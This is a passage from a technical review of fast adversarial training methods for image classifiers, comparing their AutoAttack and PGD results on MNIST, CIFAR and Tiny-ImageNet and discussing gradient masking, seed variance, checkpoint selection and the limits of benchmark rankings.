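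The evidence on other norms is stronger for the Householder method than for Sub-AT. Li and colleagues trained separate networks for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and tested each only in its own norm, so their results do not show whether robustness in one norm carries over to the other. Athalye and colleagues note that ℓ∞ training gives only limited protection under other distance measures. Li and colleagues also tested single-step Sub-AT against attacks of different sizes, but only with PGD-20. A larger perturbation budget in training improved accuracy within a certain range, especially against larger attacks. Given the ranking reversal at 8/255, that result needs repeating with AutoAttack.

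Johnson and Rim used AutoAttack in both norms. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy was 70.1% for the Householder network, 88.7% for the network trained with 40-step PGD, and 25.0% for the undefended network. The Householder network's accuracy kept falling as the budget grew, as expected if the attack is working, and reached 12.6% at 0.150. They did not extend the test to the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, where they say the defended networks retain no useful accuracy.

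#### Transfer tests

Johnson and Rim also checked the Householder network for masking by attacking it with perturbations made on other networks, at a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.075. Accuracy was 94.94% under a direct white-box attack, 97.28% under perturbations from a second network trained the same way, and 98.47% under perturbations from the undefended network. The direct attack lowered accuracy the most, as expected for a network without masking.

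This test could have exposed serious masking. AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on 11.08% of the images at this budget. If all of those perturbations had transferred, the Householder network's accuracy would have dropped to about 88%, well below the white-box figure. It fell only about one point from its clean accuracy.

However, perturbations often transfer poorly between networks with different weaknesses, even when the target masks its gradients. Perturbations from a PGD-trained network would make a useful third source, since that network relies on features that have already withstood an attack. The transfer test supports Johnson and Rim's view that the robustness is genuine, but the AutoAttack results are better evidence because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

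#### Seeds and the choice of checkpoint

When accuracy is near 50%, a test on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points, not counting differences between training runs. Li and colleagues give standard deviations for both methods in their clearest comparisons under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, Sub-AT raised GAT's accuracy from 45.29 ± 0.53% to 46.33 ± 0.37%. On CIFAR-100, Sub-AT with GradAlign reached 21.64 ± 0.22%, compared with 20.30 ± 0.11% for ordinary GradAlign with a cyclic learning rate. Both gains are about as small as those in the multi-step results, but the one on CIFAR-100 is unlikely to be due to chance.

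For single-step methods, an average over several runs can hide one that failed completely. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. These figures are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-50, the average was 47.2% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which is consistent with two runs near 52% and one near 37%. So the failed run probably looked mediocre under PGD-50 but had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

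If validation accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of the Householder method's 25 random starts is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. Selecting a start by clean accuracy could raise or lower robust accuracy, so the direction of the bias is unknown. The spread across starts is also missing. At a budget of 0.012, the Householder network leads 40-step training by 0.04 points, or four images, and a different start could easily reverse that lead. Johnson and Rim themselves ask for replication across seeds before anyone treats such margins as settled.

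Choosing a checkpoint on validation images works only if the validation attack is strong enough. Pan describes a collapsed checkpoint that scored 43.2% under PGD-10 on validation images but only about 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its FGSM and PGD directions was 0.055, so also checking the cosine would have ruled it out.

That would not have helped in the run described earlier whose robustness fell on test images but not on validation images, because the cosine stayed at 0.854. Pan thinks the network had memorised the validation distribution, but this is hard to reconcile with the 1,000 validation images being kept out of training. The validation accuracy also comes from PGD-10 and the test accuracy from PGD-50, so the network may have masked its gradients well enough to defeat only the shorter attack. Running both attacks on both sets of images would show whether the gap comes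 from the attacks or the images.

Pan also looked at which images survive AutoAttack, ranking 500 validation images by how hard they were to attack. The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.82 across 16 healthy networks, but 0.39 for a collapsed network. A method therefore deserves a closer look if its network resists attack on an unusual set of images. High agreement is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because a ranking based only on how hard the clean images are to classify reaches 0.79.

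### Where these methods stand in 2026

RobustBench ranks finished networks, and its maintainers welcome stronger attacks from others. It is less useful for ranking training methods. According to Pan and Yao, its top entries use very different architectures and training schedules, and the leading ones increasingly train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. A higher rank may therefore come from a larger network or more data. They also warn that using so many generated images can make the training data resemble the test data, which may inflate the scores.

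Sub-AT trains an 18-layer network on 45,000 real images in its main experiments, so we would learn little about weight subspaces by comparing it with those leaders. Other fast methods trained on the original images are a closer comparison. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark and for Pan's newer method, which was tested under the same protocol. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training.

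| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Pan's method has the best results among the fast methods, with a half-point lead over LIET. Pan chose the strength of the method's penalties for each dataset from small sweeps, whose results the paper reports as AutoAttack accuracies. Some of the lead may come from that tuning.

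Sub-AT is not among the benchmark's 21 methods. Its best published AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 49.14%, slightly below the methods in the table, but the protocols differ too much to rank it against them. PGD training without averaged weights reached 47.29% in Li and colleagues' experiments and 44.33% in the benchmark, a difference of about three points, which is larger than the whole spread of the CIFAR-10 column.

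Several details could explain it. Li and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate in steps. Pan and Yao trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a different schedule and label smoothing, which trains the network to make less confident predictions. The benchmark also uses averaged weights for every fast method but evidently not for its plain PGD entry, so PGD with averaged weights is the right reference.

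Comparisons within one study avoid these problems. In the Sub-AT paper, the best single-step version of Sub-AT beats PGD-10 training by 1.85 points. Testing whether that gain holds with weight averaging and label smoothing would require running Sub-AT in the benchmark's code and counting the time for its first run.

The Householder method's results can't be compared directly with those on the benchmark. Johnson and Rim tested it only on MNIST, while the benchmark's smallest task is CIFAR-10, and they measured the ℓ2 budget relative to each image's ℓ2 norm.

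### Errors that small-norm tests leave out

Even a perfect attack within the budget would find only some of a classifier's mistakes. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes it for a person, but if the picture has alternating black and white columns, the shift changes every pixel value by 1, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Johnson and Rim exclude rotations and shifts like this from their definition of small-norm adversarial examples, and AutoAttack does not search for them.

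They also exclude natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered images that differ from the training data and that a classifier gets wrong. Because these images contain no perturbation, a budget cannot describe them. Weather and image processing also cause errors outside the usual limits. In the StyleGAN experiments described earlier, the network with standard adversarial training was about half as accurate under artificial fog as under a PGD attack on the pixels.
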